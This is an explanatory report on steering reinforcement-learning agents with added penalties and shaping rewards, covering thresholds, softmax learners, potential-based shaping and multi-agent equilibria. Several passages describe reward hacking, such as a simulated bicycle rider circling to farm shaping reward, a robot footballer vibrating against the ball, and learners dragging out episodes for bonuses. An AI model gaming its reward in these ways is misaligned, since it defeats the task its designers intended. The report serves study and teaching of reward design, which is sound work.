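# Steering a learning agent by adding penalties to its reward

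## How an added penalty changes what a learner does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Whoever writes the reward therefore has a good deal of control over the behaviour. Someone who wants different behaviour but can't change the existing rewards may still be able to add a penalty for taking a particular action or being in a particular place. If the penalty is large enough, another course of action will earn more reward.

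Researchers study this method under several names. Safe reinforcement learning attaches penalties to dangerous states. Policy teaching looks at how a principal offers incentives to an agent, and reward poisoning looks at how an attacker tampers with the reward to force a behaviour. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) groups the last two together, because the calculation is nearly the same whether the party changing the reward has good or bad intentions. This report calls that party the designer and the program the learner. After the designer adds a penalty, the learner still pursues everything it pursued before but ends up behaving differently.

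### States, actions and values

A state is the learner's situation, such as its cell in a grid. An action is a choice available to it in that state, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The learner receives a reward after each action. The total reward is called the return, and the learner seeks the policy with the highest return. Many set-ups discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less.

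The value of a state is the return the learner can expect from there onwards. The value of an action, written Q, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates these values for a corridor of three cells. Entering the right-hand cell brings a reward of 1, each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the learner where it was, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value V of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives 0.976. The left-hand cell is worth 0.857. A learner with correct Q values needs no further planning, because it can take the action with the highest Q in every state.

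A learner starts with a base reward R. The designer adds a second function F, so the learner receives R + F. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, describe this additive form as the most general kind of reward shaping. Any new reward can be written this way by setting F to the new reward minus R, so the form alone rules nothing out. The effect on the learner depends on where F differs from zero and by how much.

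### Two routes to one goal

Suppose a learner can reach a goal by two routes, one of 4 steps and one of 6. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and there is no discounting. The learner can also stay put, which ends the task with a return of 0. The short route returns 10 − 4 = 6 and the long one 10 − 6 = 4, so the learner takes the short route. The designer wants it to take the long one. The reward gap, meaning the base reward the learner gives up by doing what the designer wants, is 6 − 4 = 2.

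Now put a penalty p on one cell of the short route, which then returns 6 − p.

With p = 1, the learner still crosses the cell, because the short route returns 5 after the penalty and the long route returns 4. At p = 2 the routes tie. With p = 3 the short route returns 3, so the learner takes the long route, incurs no penalty and finishes with 4, which is 2 less than it got before the designer added the penalty. Because a tie can go either way, a careful designer sets p = 2 + ε, where ε is the margin by which the long route's return must exceed the short route's. A larger penalty makes no further difference to this learner, which takes the long route and incurs no penalty whether p is 3 or 300.

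The threshold depends only on how good the next-best option is. A penalty of 3 is enough here whether the cell is a flower bed or a minefield, but it would not be enough if somebody blocked the long route.

Penalizing both routes can stop the agent from taking either. If the penalty is more than 6 on the short route and more than 4 on the long one, both routes have negative returns and the agent does better by staying put. *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar collapse in language-model agents trained on a penalty with no reward for finishing the task.

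The learner may also escape the penalty some of the time. If the designer catches a crossing with probability d, the expected penalty is d × p, and the threshold rises from 2 to 2/d. That is 4 if the designer catches half the crossings and 20 if the designer catches one in ten. The economist Gary Becker based his theory of law enforcement on this product. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), he assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. He also showed that raising the probability of conviction deters as much as raising the punishment by the same proportion only if the person is indifferent to risk. People who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction, while people who dislike it respond more to a heavier punishment.

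Discounting also moves the threshold. With γ = 0.9 and the 10 arriving on the final step, the short route is now worth 3.85 and the long one 1.22, a gap of 2.63. A penalty applied on the first step has to exceed 2.63, while one applied on the third step has to exceed 3.25, because discounting reduces it to 81% of its size. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats a harsher version, in which a bad action leads within H steps to a trap with a penalty of C on every step forever. For the safe action to be better in all cases, C must exceed (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max, where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards, so a longer delay before the trap requires a larger penalty.

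The teaching tool in Jueng's *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) uses a five-by-five grid with a goal eight steps from the start and a pit four steps from it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, each step subtracts 0.1, and γ = 0.95. The designer of an exercise can change the reward for entering the pit. Jueng found by bisection that the best policy switches from the goal to the pit when the pit's reward exceeds 7.774. This matches a direct calculation. From the start, the goal is worth 6.38 and a pit with reward x is worth 0.857x − 0.285, and the two are equal when x is about 7.774. If the pit's reward were 20, a designer who wanted the learner to go to the goal would have to add a penalty of a little over 12.2 for entering the pit.

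### When the designer cannot see the routes

The figure of two is easy to work out when both routes are known. A designer who knows less needs a larger penalty. At a single decision where all the values lie between known bounds, any penalty larger than the distance between the bounds is enough, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) derives the penalty needed in that case. It also discusses action masking, which removes the unwanted action from the learner's options and needs no penalty, but requires control over what the learner can execute.

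For whole tasks, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a penalty for unsafe end states that works whatever the details of the task reward. Its formula multiplies the range of possible rewards per step by D/C. D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish. C measures how much the learner's choices, rather than chance, determine whether it ends up safe, and it equals 1 when nothing is random. The paper's smallest example is a chain of four states with a reward of −1 per move, in which the unsafe state is one move away and the goal is two. With a penalty of 1, the unsafe state is still the better option, while any penalty above 2 sends the learner to the goal. The formula also gives 2 in this example, but in other tasks it can give a much larger penalty than needed. Applied loosely to the two routes, where the reward per step is between −1 and 9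 and the longest route has 6 steps, it gives 60, although 2 would have been enough.

In theory, a larger penalty than necessary does no harm. Massiani, Heim and colleagues proved in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) that, for a broad class of deterministic systems with bounded rewards, some finite penalty always makes the best controller avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable. Every larger penalty also works, and the resulting controller is the best one for the original task among those that never fail. In practice, they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be preferable, because very large penalties can hamper exploration and make the computation unstable. Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the effect of penalty size in a small grid with a lava cell, where one move in four went in a random direction. Learners given weak penalties still fell into the lava, while strong penalties made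 them take longer to settle on a policy.

### A learner that chooses by softmax

So far the learner has always taken the better route, however slim its advantage. Many learners choose at random with a bias towards what is better. Under the softmax rule the chance of each option is proportional to exp(value/T), where T, the temperature, sets how much randomness there is. With T = 1 and only the two routes on offer, the chance of the short one is

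exp(6 − p) / (exp(6 − p) + exp(4)) = 1 / (1 + exp(p − 2)).

The threshold has turned into a slope. The expected penalty paid is p times this chance.

| Penalty p | Route of a strict maximiser | Softmax: chance of short route | Softmax: expected penalty paid | Softmax: expected base reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | short | 0.88 | 0 | 5.76 |
| 1 | short | 0.73 | 0.73 | 5.46 |
| 2 | tie | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
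| 3 | long | 0.27 | 0.81 | 4.54 |
| 4 | long | 0.12 | 0.48 | 4.24 |
| 6 | long | 0.02 | 0.11 | 4.04 |
| 10 | long | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 4.00 |

As p increases, the learner's expected penalty first rises, because it still crosses often and each crossing is penalized more, and then falls, because it seldom crosses. The expected penalty peaks at exactly p = 2, where it equals 1. This peak coincides with the old threshold only because the gap here is twice the temperature. An intermediate p is therefore the worst choice for a designer who wants to keep the expected penalty low.

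Here, unlike with the strict maximiser, raising p from 3 to 10 makes the learner less likely to choose the penalised action, but no finite penalty rules that action out. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) makes the same point about a language model that chooses strategies for emotional-support conversations. Under a softmax policy, the probability of a safe choice approaches 1 only as the penalty grows without limit, so the paper treats the result as motivation and claims no guarantee.

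### Learners that miss the threshold

The threshold describes the best policy under R + F, but a learner may not find that policy during training. In Jueng's grid, when the pit's reward is 5, well under 7.774, the best policy still goes to the goal. Jueng trained ten learners on this grid with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of action values and moves each entry towards the reward just received plus the value of the best next action. All ten ended up in the pit. The pit is nearer and ends the episode, so they rarely got far enough to learn the goal's value. A designer who cut the pit's reward from 20 to 5 would have applied a penalty of 15, well over the required 12.2, and would have seen no change with fresh learners on those settings.

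A second failure comes from the way some training methods rescale reward. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents on harmless requests in which, about one time in ten, a hidden hazard made direct action destructive. Checking first would prevent the damage but lowers the reward slightly every time. By the reasoning above, a penalty more than ten times the reward lost by checking should make checking worthwhile. The agents were trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight does damage and the other seven score about the same. After rescaling, the bad attempt's score is close to −√7, or −2.65, whether the penalty was 10 or 10,000, because the standard deviation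 grows in proportion to the penalty. Groups in which nothing went wrong contain no penalty and keep training the agent not to check. Dong and colleagues multiplied the negative rewards by 4 and by 8, but the agents still rarely checked first, and most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation. The calculation in the two-route example fails here because it assumes that the learner compares raw amounts of reward.

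### Four costs

"What does the penalty cost?" has four answers, and papers in this area differ over which one they minimise.

*Modification size* is how far the announced reward differs from the base reward. Banihashem and colleagues measure it as a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a single penalty of 3 has size 3. *Realised cost* is the total penalty or bonus the learner actually receives while acting, which is zero for a strict maximiser facing that penalty. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, make the same distinction for bonuses. Their principal's budget must cover every bonus it announces, even those the agent may never collect. The *base reward lost* by the learner is 2 in the example. Banihashem and colleagues track it as a separate term by scoring the learner's new policy under the original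 reward.

| Change | Route taken | Modification size | Realised cost | Base reward lost | Learner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 on the short route | short | 1 | 1, paid by learner | 0 | 5 |
| Penalty of 3 on the short route | long | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Bonus of 3 on the long route | long | 3 | 3, paid by designer | 2 | 7 |

The table leaves out the resources the designer needs for observing and enforcing. Even if the learner never incurs the penalty, someone must keep watching the cell, or the learner will eventually discover that it can cross without being penalised. Becker gives figures for human law enforcement. In 1965 the public spent more than $3 billion on police and courts in the United States, an average of about $500 for each reported major felony. A designer can watch less and raise the penalty, since a penalty of 20 applied one time in ten has the same expected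 value as a certain penalty of 2, but that increases both the modification size and the penalty an unlucky or imperfect learner receives when caught.

Penalties also differ in who gains when they are imposed. Becker noted that a fine is a transfer, so society loses almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it, whereas a prison term is a loss to both the offender and the public. In a simulation, nobody receives the penalty.

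### Penalising one action or rewarding the others

At a single decision, a penalty on one option affects the learner's choice in the same way as an equal bonus on all the others. Subtracting 3 from the short route leaves it at 3, with the long route at 4 and staying put at 0. Adding 3 to the other two options instead gives 6, 7 and 3. The differences between options are the same in both cases, and both the strict maximiser and the softmax learner respond only to those differences. However, if the learner takes the long route, the bonus leaves the designer 3 worse off than the penalty would, and the learner gets 7 instead of 4.

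Over a sequence of steps, the equivalence also requires that every course of action collect the constant equally often. Suppose the designer adds the same amount c to every step. The short route now returns 6 + 4c and the long one 4 + 6c, while staying put still returns 0 because it involves no steps. A uniform bonus above 1 makes the long route best. A uniform penalty above 1.5 makes both routes worse than nothing, so the learner stays put. If every option lasted exactly six steps, each would gain 6c and the learner's choice would not change. The constant changes the choice here because the learner can end early. It can also do so when the learner can delay, because a bonus then rewards extra steps. If the designer gives the learner 3 for each step it spends off the forbidden cell, and the step penalty is 1, the learner gains 2 from every pointless step and need never reach the goal.

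Experiments have shown learners both prolonging episodes to collect rewards and ending them early to avoid penalties. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes two in which the learner can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. It should keep moving when every step pays +1 and leave when every step pays −1. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested positive and negative rewards in grid tasks, using learners whose reward came from comparing their behavior with demonstrations. With all-positive rewards, the learners ran to the time limit in every environment and failed the task. All-negative rewards worked well where success was the only way to end an episode. Where there were several ways to end it, episodes were shorter and learners succeeded less often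 because they took the nearest exit.

The remedies for this need tuning. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) suggests either a penalty for ending early or an "alive bonus" on all other steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tried alive bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker, and the bonus of 1 did best by a clear margin. Without a bonus, the walker had trouble discovering a basic gait. With too large a bonus, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of its reward. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) chooses the sign of the rewards to suit the task, and uses negative rewards for a landing exercise where ending the episode generally meant success.

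### In what sense the goal is unchanged

People often say that this method redirects a learner "without changing its goal". The phrase can mean at least three things, and in the two-route example some of them are true and others are false.

It can mean that the base reward still counts in full. The learner maximises R + F, and R has the same weight as before. Under a penalty of 3, each step still lowers the learner's total and the 10 still raises it. If the short route's advantage grew from 2 to 5, the learner would cross the cell despite the penalty. Becker similarly held that offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but different benefits and costs. This sense is weak because it holds for every added penalty, however large. With a penalty of a million, R would still count in full, but in practice the learner would never cross the cell.

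An added penalty can change the learner's route without changing where it ends up. At p = 3, the learner takes a different route but still reaches the goal. When both routes carry heavy penalties, however, the learner stays put, even though R still counts in full.

Leaving the goal unchanged can also mean leaving the best policy unchanged. By that standard, a penalty that works changes the goal, because its purpose is to make a different policy best. Only special additions to the reward leave the best policy unchanged in every environment, mainly those whose terms cancel when summed along a path.

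One objection to all three is that the learner never receives R and F separately. It receives only their sum, and the division into a base part and an added part exists only in the designer's records. The "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues quote, holds that all that people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a received signal. If so, changing the signal changes the goal, and "R still counts in full" describes how somebody composed the new goal. The objection is correct about a learner that knows only the sum of R and F. It has less force when the learner has R independently of the designer, as with an offender's gains or a driver's wish to get home.

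The base reward may itself be a mixture. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine things wanted for their own sake with things wanted as a means to them. The step cost of 1 could represent real fuel, or an earlier designer could have added it to discourage dawdling. If it was added to discourage dawdling, the learner that goes round loses 2 in reward without anyone losing something they cared about.

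Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward is not, in general, a trained system's goal, but shapes its dispositions by strengthening whatever computations led to the reward. On this account, a system rewarded for putting away trash would come to care about trash being put away, and would not usually give up a clean room to get reward. Turner limits the claim to methods that adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives, and accepts that an algorithm which computes values for every state until they settle does end up pursuing reward wherever it can be found. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs either way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* takes seriously the possibility that trained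 systems come to pursue reward or something closely related, such as the return on a single action.

In the example of the two routes, the dispute is about what the learner acquires from a penalty of 3. If the learner pursues reward, it learns a fact about the penalty, which matters as long as the penalty is in place. If reward shapes dispositions, the learner may develop a habit of going around the penalized cell or an aversion to it, and either could persist after the penalty is removed.

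### What happens when the penalty is lifted

The prediction is exact for an ideal learner, which knows R + F at every moment and always follows the best policy for it. If the penalty drops from 3 to 2.5, the learner's behaviour doesn't change. If it drops to 1.9, the learner immediately switches back to the short route, for a return of 4.1 after the penalty. If the penalty is removed altogether, the return goes back to 6. For an ideal softmax learner, removing the penalty immediately raises the chance of taking the short route from 27% back to 88%. In both cases, later behaviour doesn't depend on how large the penalty was or how long it lasted.

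A learner that relies on experience has to discover that a penalty has been removed. In an example where each route is a single choice, a penalty of 3 has taught the learner that the short route is worth 3 and the long one 4. If it always takes the route with the higher estimate, it never tries the short one again and so never learns that the penalty is gone. A softmax learner does try it again, after a delay that depends on the old penalty. At p = 3 it was still taking the short route about once in four tries, so it finds out almost immediately. At p = 10 it took that route about once in 3,000 tries. Jueng's grid shows the same effect on a small scale. After 50,000 episodes, the remaining errors were in states far from the start, which the learners seldom visited and so seldom updated. A system whose training has ended updates nothing, so a fixed policy that takes the long route will keep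 taking it unless it can detect the current penalty from its surroundings.

A learner that keeps taking the long route after the penalty is removed may have acquired a new disposition, or may simply not have tried the short route since. A designer can find out which by sending it down the short route a few times while it is still learning. If each trip moves the stored estimate 30% of the way towards the return received, two trips are enough to undo a penalty of 3, and five are enough to undo a penalty of 10.

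## Learning to ride a bicycle: which added rewards change the best policy

Designers often add rewards to help a learner finish its task sooner, without intending to change what it ends up doing. Researchers call this shaping, a term from animal training. The lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) give the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for approaching the slippers, picking them up and finally bringing them. Without the early rewards, the dog might never fetch the slippers by chance, so the owner would have nothing to reward. A learning program needs such help for the same reason. But the extra rewards count like any others, and if they are easy enough to collect, collecting them becomes the program's best policy.

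### The rider that went in circles

In the 1990s Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. Randløv describes the basic task in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the learner receives the angle of the handlebars, the tilt of the bicycle, and how fast each is changing. It then chooses one of nine combinations of how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. The reward is −1 for falling and 0 at every other step. To succeed, the learner must stay up for 1,000 seconds, long enough to ride 2.8 km.

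In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) then set a harder task, in which the learner had to balance and also ride to a goal a kilometre away. The goal was too far to reach by luck, so in their first experiments they added a reward for driving towards it, but no penalty for driving away. The learner rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

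A rough calculation shows why circling earned more reward. Suppose the rider receives an added reward of 1 for every metre it moves closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, half of each lap brings it about 60 metres closer and the other half takes it back, so it earns about 60 per lap. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000, but only once. After 17 laps, or about 19 minutes at the bicycle's speed, the circling rider has earned more, and it can keep going for as long as the simulation runs.

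The reward only partly explains the circles. A rider heading straight for the goal earns 2.8 per second, while a circling rider averages 0.9, so a learner that discounts the future heavily ought to ride straight at first. Randløv and Alstrøm also gave a physical reason, which is that circles of a certain size are very stable on a bicycle. Circling therefore helped the learner stay upright while still earning reward.

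In Parr's version of the story, the added reward is for balancing, and the rider circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. He also describes a robot footballer that is rewarded for touching the ball, so it "vibrates" against the ball without ever shooting. In each case, the learner can collect a small reward repeatedly, and the total exceeds a large reward that comes once.

A penalty for moving away from the goal can stop the rider from circling to collect reward, but it must exactly match the reward for moving closer, so that every loop adds up to zero. If the rider gets 1 for each metre gained and loses 0.5 for each metre lost, a lap that gains and loses 60 metres still earns 30. If it loses 2 for each metre lost, the same lap totals −60 and the circling stops, but the rider is also penalized for harmless detours. A rider that has to swing back 5 metres to avoid a fall loses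 10, then earns only 5 for making up the distance.

### Additions that cancel

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general form of this repair in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives the added reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that an addition of this form leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment, and that no other form guarantees this.

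The first half of the theorem follows from adding up F along a path. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the path goes on forever, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the first term on the right shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on where the learner starts, so it changes every policy's return equally and preserves both the order of the policies and the gaps between them.

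Parr's slides reach the same result through action values. If Q(s, a) is the value of an action under the base reward, its value after shaping is Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the values of all actions in a state change by the same amount. A softmax learner's action probabilities depend only on the differences between these values, so once it has learned the new values, its probabilities are also the same as under the base reward.

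Suppose the cell on the short route in the previous section, where the two routes return 6 and 4, has a potential of −3. All other states have a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. The learner loses 3 on entering the cell and gains 3 on leaving it, so the short route still returns 6 and the learner still takes it. The same would be true with a potential of −300. The plain penalty of 3 diverted the learner only because no later reward cancelled it.

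A designer who wants to divert a learner can accidentally cancel their own penalty. If they add a penalty for entering a dangerous area and a bonus of the same size for leaving it, the two cancel out for any learner that passes through.

With discounting, the reward for leaving the cell has to be larger than the penalty for entering it because it arrives later. At γ = 0.9 and a potential of −3, the learner loses 2.7 on entering and gains 3 on leaving one step later, which is worth 2.7 at the time of entry. If it waits in the cell, it receives 0.3 per step. A designer who forgets the discount and uses 3 both times leaves the learner 0.3 worse off for crossing, which is enough to divert it if the two routes are nearly equal. Parr notes that practitioners sometimes skip the discount. The exact guarantee requires the designer to know the learner's γ, which an outsider may not know.

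### Why no other form is safe everywhere

The argument for the second half of the theorem is also short. Suppose the designer adds F to the reward, and let e be a resting state where the task is over and nothing more happens. From a state s, the learner can move directly to e or go through another state s′. The direct move adds F(s, e), and the detour adds F(s, s′) + γF(s′, e).

If these two totals are equal for every s and s′, then F(s, s′) = F(s, e) − γF(s′, e), which is the potential-based form with Φ(s) = −F(s, e). So if F is not potential-based, the two totals differ for some s and s′. One can then construct a task in which those are the only two options, and choose base rewards so that the option with the smaller addition is better before F is added, but by less than the difference between the two additions. Adding F makes the other option best. The same argument covers an F that depends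 on the action, because two actions that lead to the same state can then bring different additions.

The two-route example with a plain penalty of 3 is a task of this kind. Both routes have the same start and goal. The penalty adds −3 to the reward of one route and 0 to the other, and their base rewards differ by only 2.

The theorem allows additions that aren't potential-based to leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks. For example, a plain penalty of 1 on the short route isn't potential-based, but the learner still takes that route. A designer would have to know the gap of 2 to be sure of this in advance. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. A designer who knows the task well can choose from more harmless additions than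 one who needs additions that are safe in any task.

### Where the path ends

If a path stops after T steps, the total addition is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first term may not be zero. The learner then receives an extra reward or penalty that depends on where it stops. The usual fix is to set the potential to 0 at every ending. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) report in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that the guarantee also covers tasks with a finite horizon. The designer still has to cancel the first term when time runs out.

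The remedy adds a reward when the rider falls, which can look strange, but it makes the total added reward the same whether the rider crashes or reaches the goal. Suppose the bicycle starts 1,000 metres from the goal, its potential is minus its distance to the goal in metres, and there is no discounting. A rider that falls after travelling 500 metres towards the goal has already collected 500. If the fallen bicycle has a potential of 0, the rider receives another 500 when it falls, for a total of 1,000. A rider that falls at the start also gets 1,000, as does one that reaches the goal. Only the base reward therefore distinguishes a crash from an arrival.

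If the designer leaves out that correction, the rider has a reason to get as close to the goal as possible before it falls. The distortion is worst under a short time limit. In 100 seconds the bicycle covers 280 metres, so it can't reach a goal a kilometre away, and the best policy under the base reward is to stay up. Without the correction, the potential adds a reward of up to 280 for riding towards the goal, while the penalty for falling is 1, so the rider should accept an almost certain fall to gain a few more metres.

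Endings also explain why a uniform bonus changed the learner's choice in the previous section. In a task that never ends, a bonus of 1 on every step is potential-based. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state gives F = −9 + 10 = 1. In a task that can end, the potential at the end must be 0, so the bonus on the last step would have to be 10 instead of 1. The extra 9 is the discounted value of the bonuses the learner gives up by stopping.

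### What a refunded penalty does to exploration

The theorem concerns the best policy, which a learner finds only after some experience. Until then, a penalty can steer the learner even if a later reward cancels it. The first time the learner enters the cell with a potential of −3, it receives the penalty but has no estimate yet of the reward it will get for leaving.

Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding a potential-based reward is equivalent to changing the learner's starting estimates. One learner receives the added reward and starts with every action value at 0. The other receives no added reward but starts with every action value equal to the potential of its state. If both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts at every step. To check the first update by hand, suppose each learner moves its estimates halfway towards what it observes, with no discounting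 and a reward of −1 per step.

- The first learner enters the cell, receives −1 − 3 = −4 and moves its estimate from 0 to −2.
- The second receives −1 and finds that its estimate for the cell is −3. The total is again −4, and its estimate also moves to −2.

A learner that has discovered the deposit but not the refund will underrate the short route. It may then never cross the cell again and discover the refund, just as a learner may never discover that a penalty has been lifted. In that case, the designer's penalty will have diverted the learner even though, by the theorem, it does not change the best policy.

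The most helpful potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the two-route task, the start is worth 6 and the next cell on the short route is worth 7, because one step fewer remains. The first step on the short route therefore gives a shaped reward of −1 + (7 − 6) = 0. The first step on the long route leads to a state worth 5, so it gives −1 + (5 − 6) = −2. The learner sees the full difference of 2 on the first step, whereas without shaping it would have to complete both routes first. Parr notes that with this potential, value iteration, a standard method for calculating values, finishes in a single pass.

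Anyone who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice designers guess. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, Parr suggests a potential equal to minus the tilt of the pole, which penalizes tipping before the learner's estimates reflect the crash it leads to. A bad guess wastes exploration and slows learning, but it doesn't change the best policy.

### Two learners and three equilibria

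When several learners share an environment, a temporary change in exploration can have a permanent effect. There may be no single best policy to return to, because each learner's best policy depends on what the others do. Researchers look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no learner can raise its return by changing only its own policy.

Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based additions leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, no matter how many of the learners receive them. The proof uses the same cancellation: when the other learners' policies are fixed, the addition shifts all of one learner's returns by −Φ(s₀), so its best response stays the same. They also argued that shaping can change which equilibrium the learners reach, because a learner that explores differently changes what all the others experience.

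They tested this on a game with two Q-learners and three moves per episode. On the first move, the first learner chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky branch. On the risky branch, each learner picks a or b. The reward is 10 if the letters match and −10 if they differ. The three equilibria are the safe branch, both picking a, and both picking b. Picking different letters is never an equilibrium, because the first learner could switch to the safe branch.

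The risky branch is only slightly better than the safe one, and only for learners that coordinate well. They have to match more than 95% of the time for the risky branch to average more than 9. Two learners that pick at random match half the time and average 0, so the safe branch looks much better early in training.

Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times, for 100,000 episodes each time. The learners took the action with the highest estimated value, except for occasional random choices, and future rewards were not discounted. One group received no shaping, a second received potentials that favoured matching, and a third received potentials that favoured a mismatch. A fourth group received bonuses for entering certain states and kept those bonuses after leaving them.

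| Group | Added reward | Where the learners ended up |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | None | Matching, 72% of the time |
| Helpful potentials | 5 at the start, 10 on the risky branch, 15 for a match | Matching, 100% of the time |
| Misleading potentials | 5 at the start, 10 on the risky branch, 15 for a mismatch | The safe branch |
| Plain bonuses | 5 at the start, 10 on the risky branch, 30 for a mismatch | Mismatching |

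Because the potential is 0 after the last move, the additions total −5 on every path in the second and third groups. This leaves the differences between the learners' final rewards unchanged, yet one group always matched and the other never did. The misleading potentials probably drew the learners into early mismatches, which made the risky branch look bad. Once the first learner preferred the safe branch, the two had few chances to practise matching. They did not settle on mismatching, which is not an equilibrium.

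The plain bonuses did change the equilibria. Excluding the initial 5 that everyone gets, a mismatch now gives −10 + 10 + 30 = 30, a match gives 20, and the safe branch still gives 9.

Shaping also affected learning speed. Learners with misleading potentials settled on the safe branch after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped learners took 29,000 to settle. After 2,000 episodes, learners with helpful potentials were already more likely to match than unshaped learners were at any point.

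The game is small, and the designer who set the helpful potentials already knew that matching was best and gave it the highest potential. The experiment shows that potentials can determine which equilibrium two learners reach, but not how often a designer who knew less would choose helpful ones. Devlin and Kudenko also cite an earlier result by Monica Babes and Michael Littman, who found that a shaped learner could lead an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

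A designer who steers this way knows the total added reward in advance, and it would have been zero on every path if the potential at the start had been 0. But the designer can only steer the learners toward equilibria that already exist. Payments that the learners keep, as in the stag hunt discussed later, can also change what each learner gains by cooperating.

### A teacher that penalises mistakes

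Suppose a second program acts as a teacher, subtracting a fixed amount c from the learner's reward whenever it classifies an action as wrong. This natural way of giving advice isn't potential-based, because the penalty depends on the action and no later reward offsets it.

If the teacher is always right, the penalties leave the best policy unchanged for any c, because that policy never incurs one and no penalty improves any other policy. This result depends on the teacher's accuracy, since a penalty of this form can change the best policy when the teacher is wrong.

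A mistaken teacher can change the best policy if its penalties add up to more than the difference in return between the routes. In the two-route task, suppose the teacher wrongly considers the long route better. If it penalizes the learner only for turning into the short route, the penalty c must exceed 2 to change the learner's route. If it penalizes all four steps of the short route, any c above 0.5 is enough. At 0.6 per step, which is small next to the goal's reward of 10, the short route returns 6 − 2.4 = 3.6, so the learner takes the long route for 4.

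The kind of mistake the teacher makes matters more than the number. Suppose an agent chooses between a right and a wrong action, the teacher misjudges each at random one time in five, and c = 3. The right action then receives an average penalty of 0.6 and the wrong one 2.4, so the penalties still favour the right action by 1.8. Random errors shrink this advantage but don't reverse it, as long as the teacher is right more than half the time. By contrast, a teacher that is right in 99 states out of 100 will change the best policy if it always penalises the right action at the one junction that matters and c is larger than the gap there.

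Keeping c below the smallest reward gap would avoid this for a single decision, but a designer seldom knows that gap. It is safer for the teacher to rate states and the designer to use those ratings as potentials. A mistaken rating then slows a single learner down without changing its best policy. With several learners, it can still permanently worsen what they learn, as the misleading potentials did in Devlin and Kudenko's game.

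Rating states is a clumsy way to give advice about actions. Devlin and Kudenko mention an extension called potential-based advice, in which the potential depends on the action as well as the state. The terms still cancel along a path, except for −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. If the teacher rates the turn into the short route at −3 and everything else at 0, the learner's estimate for the short route is 9 instead of 6. The learner has to add the −3 back whenever it compares its options. That requires changing how the learner chooses, which a designer who controls only the reward cannot do.

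## A principal with a small budget: paying for a change of route in a decision tree

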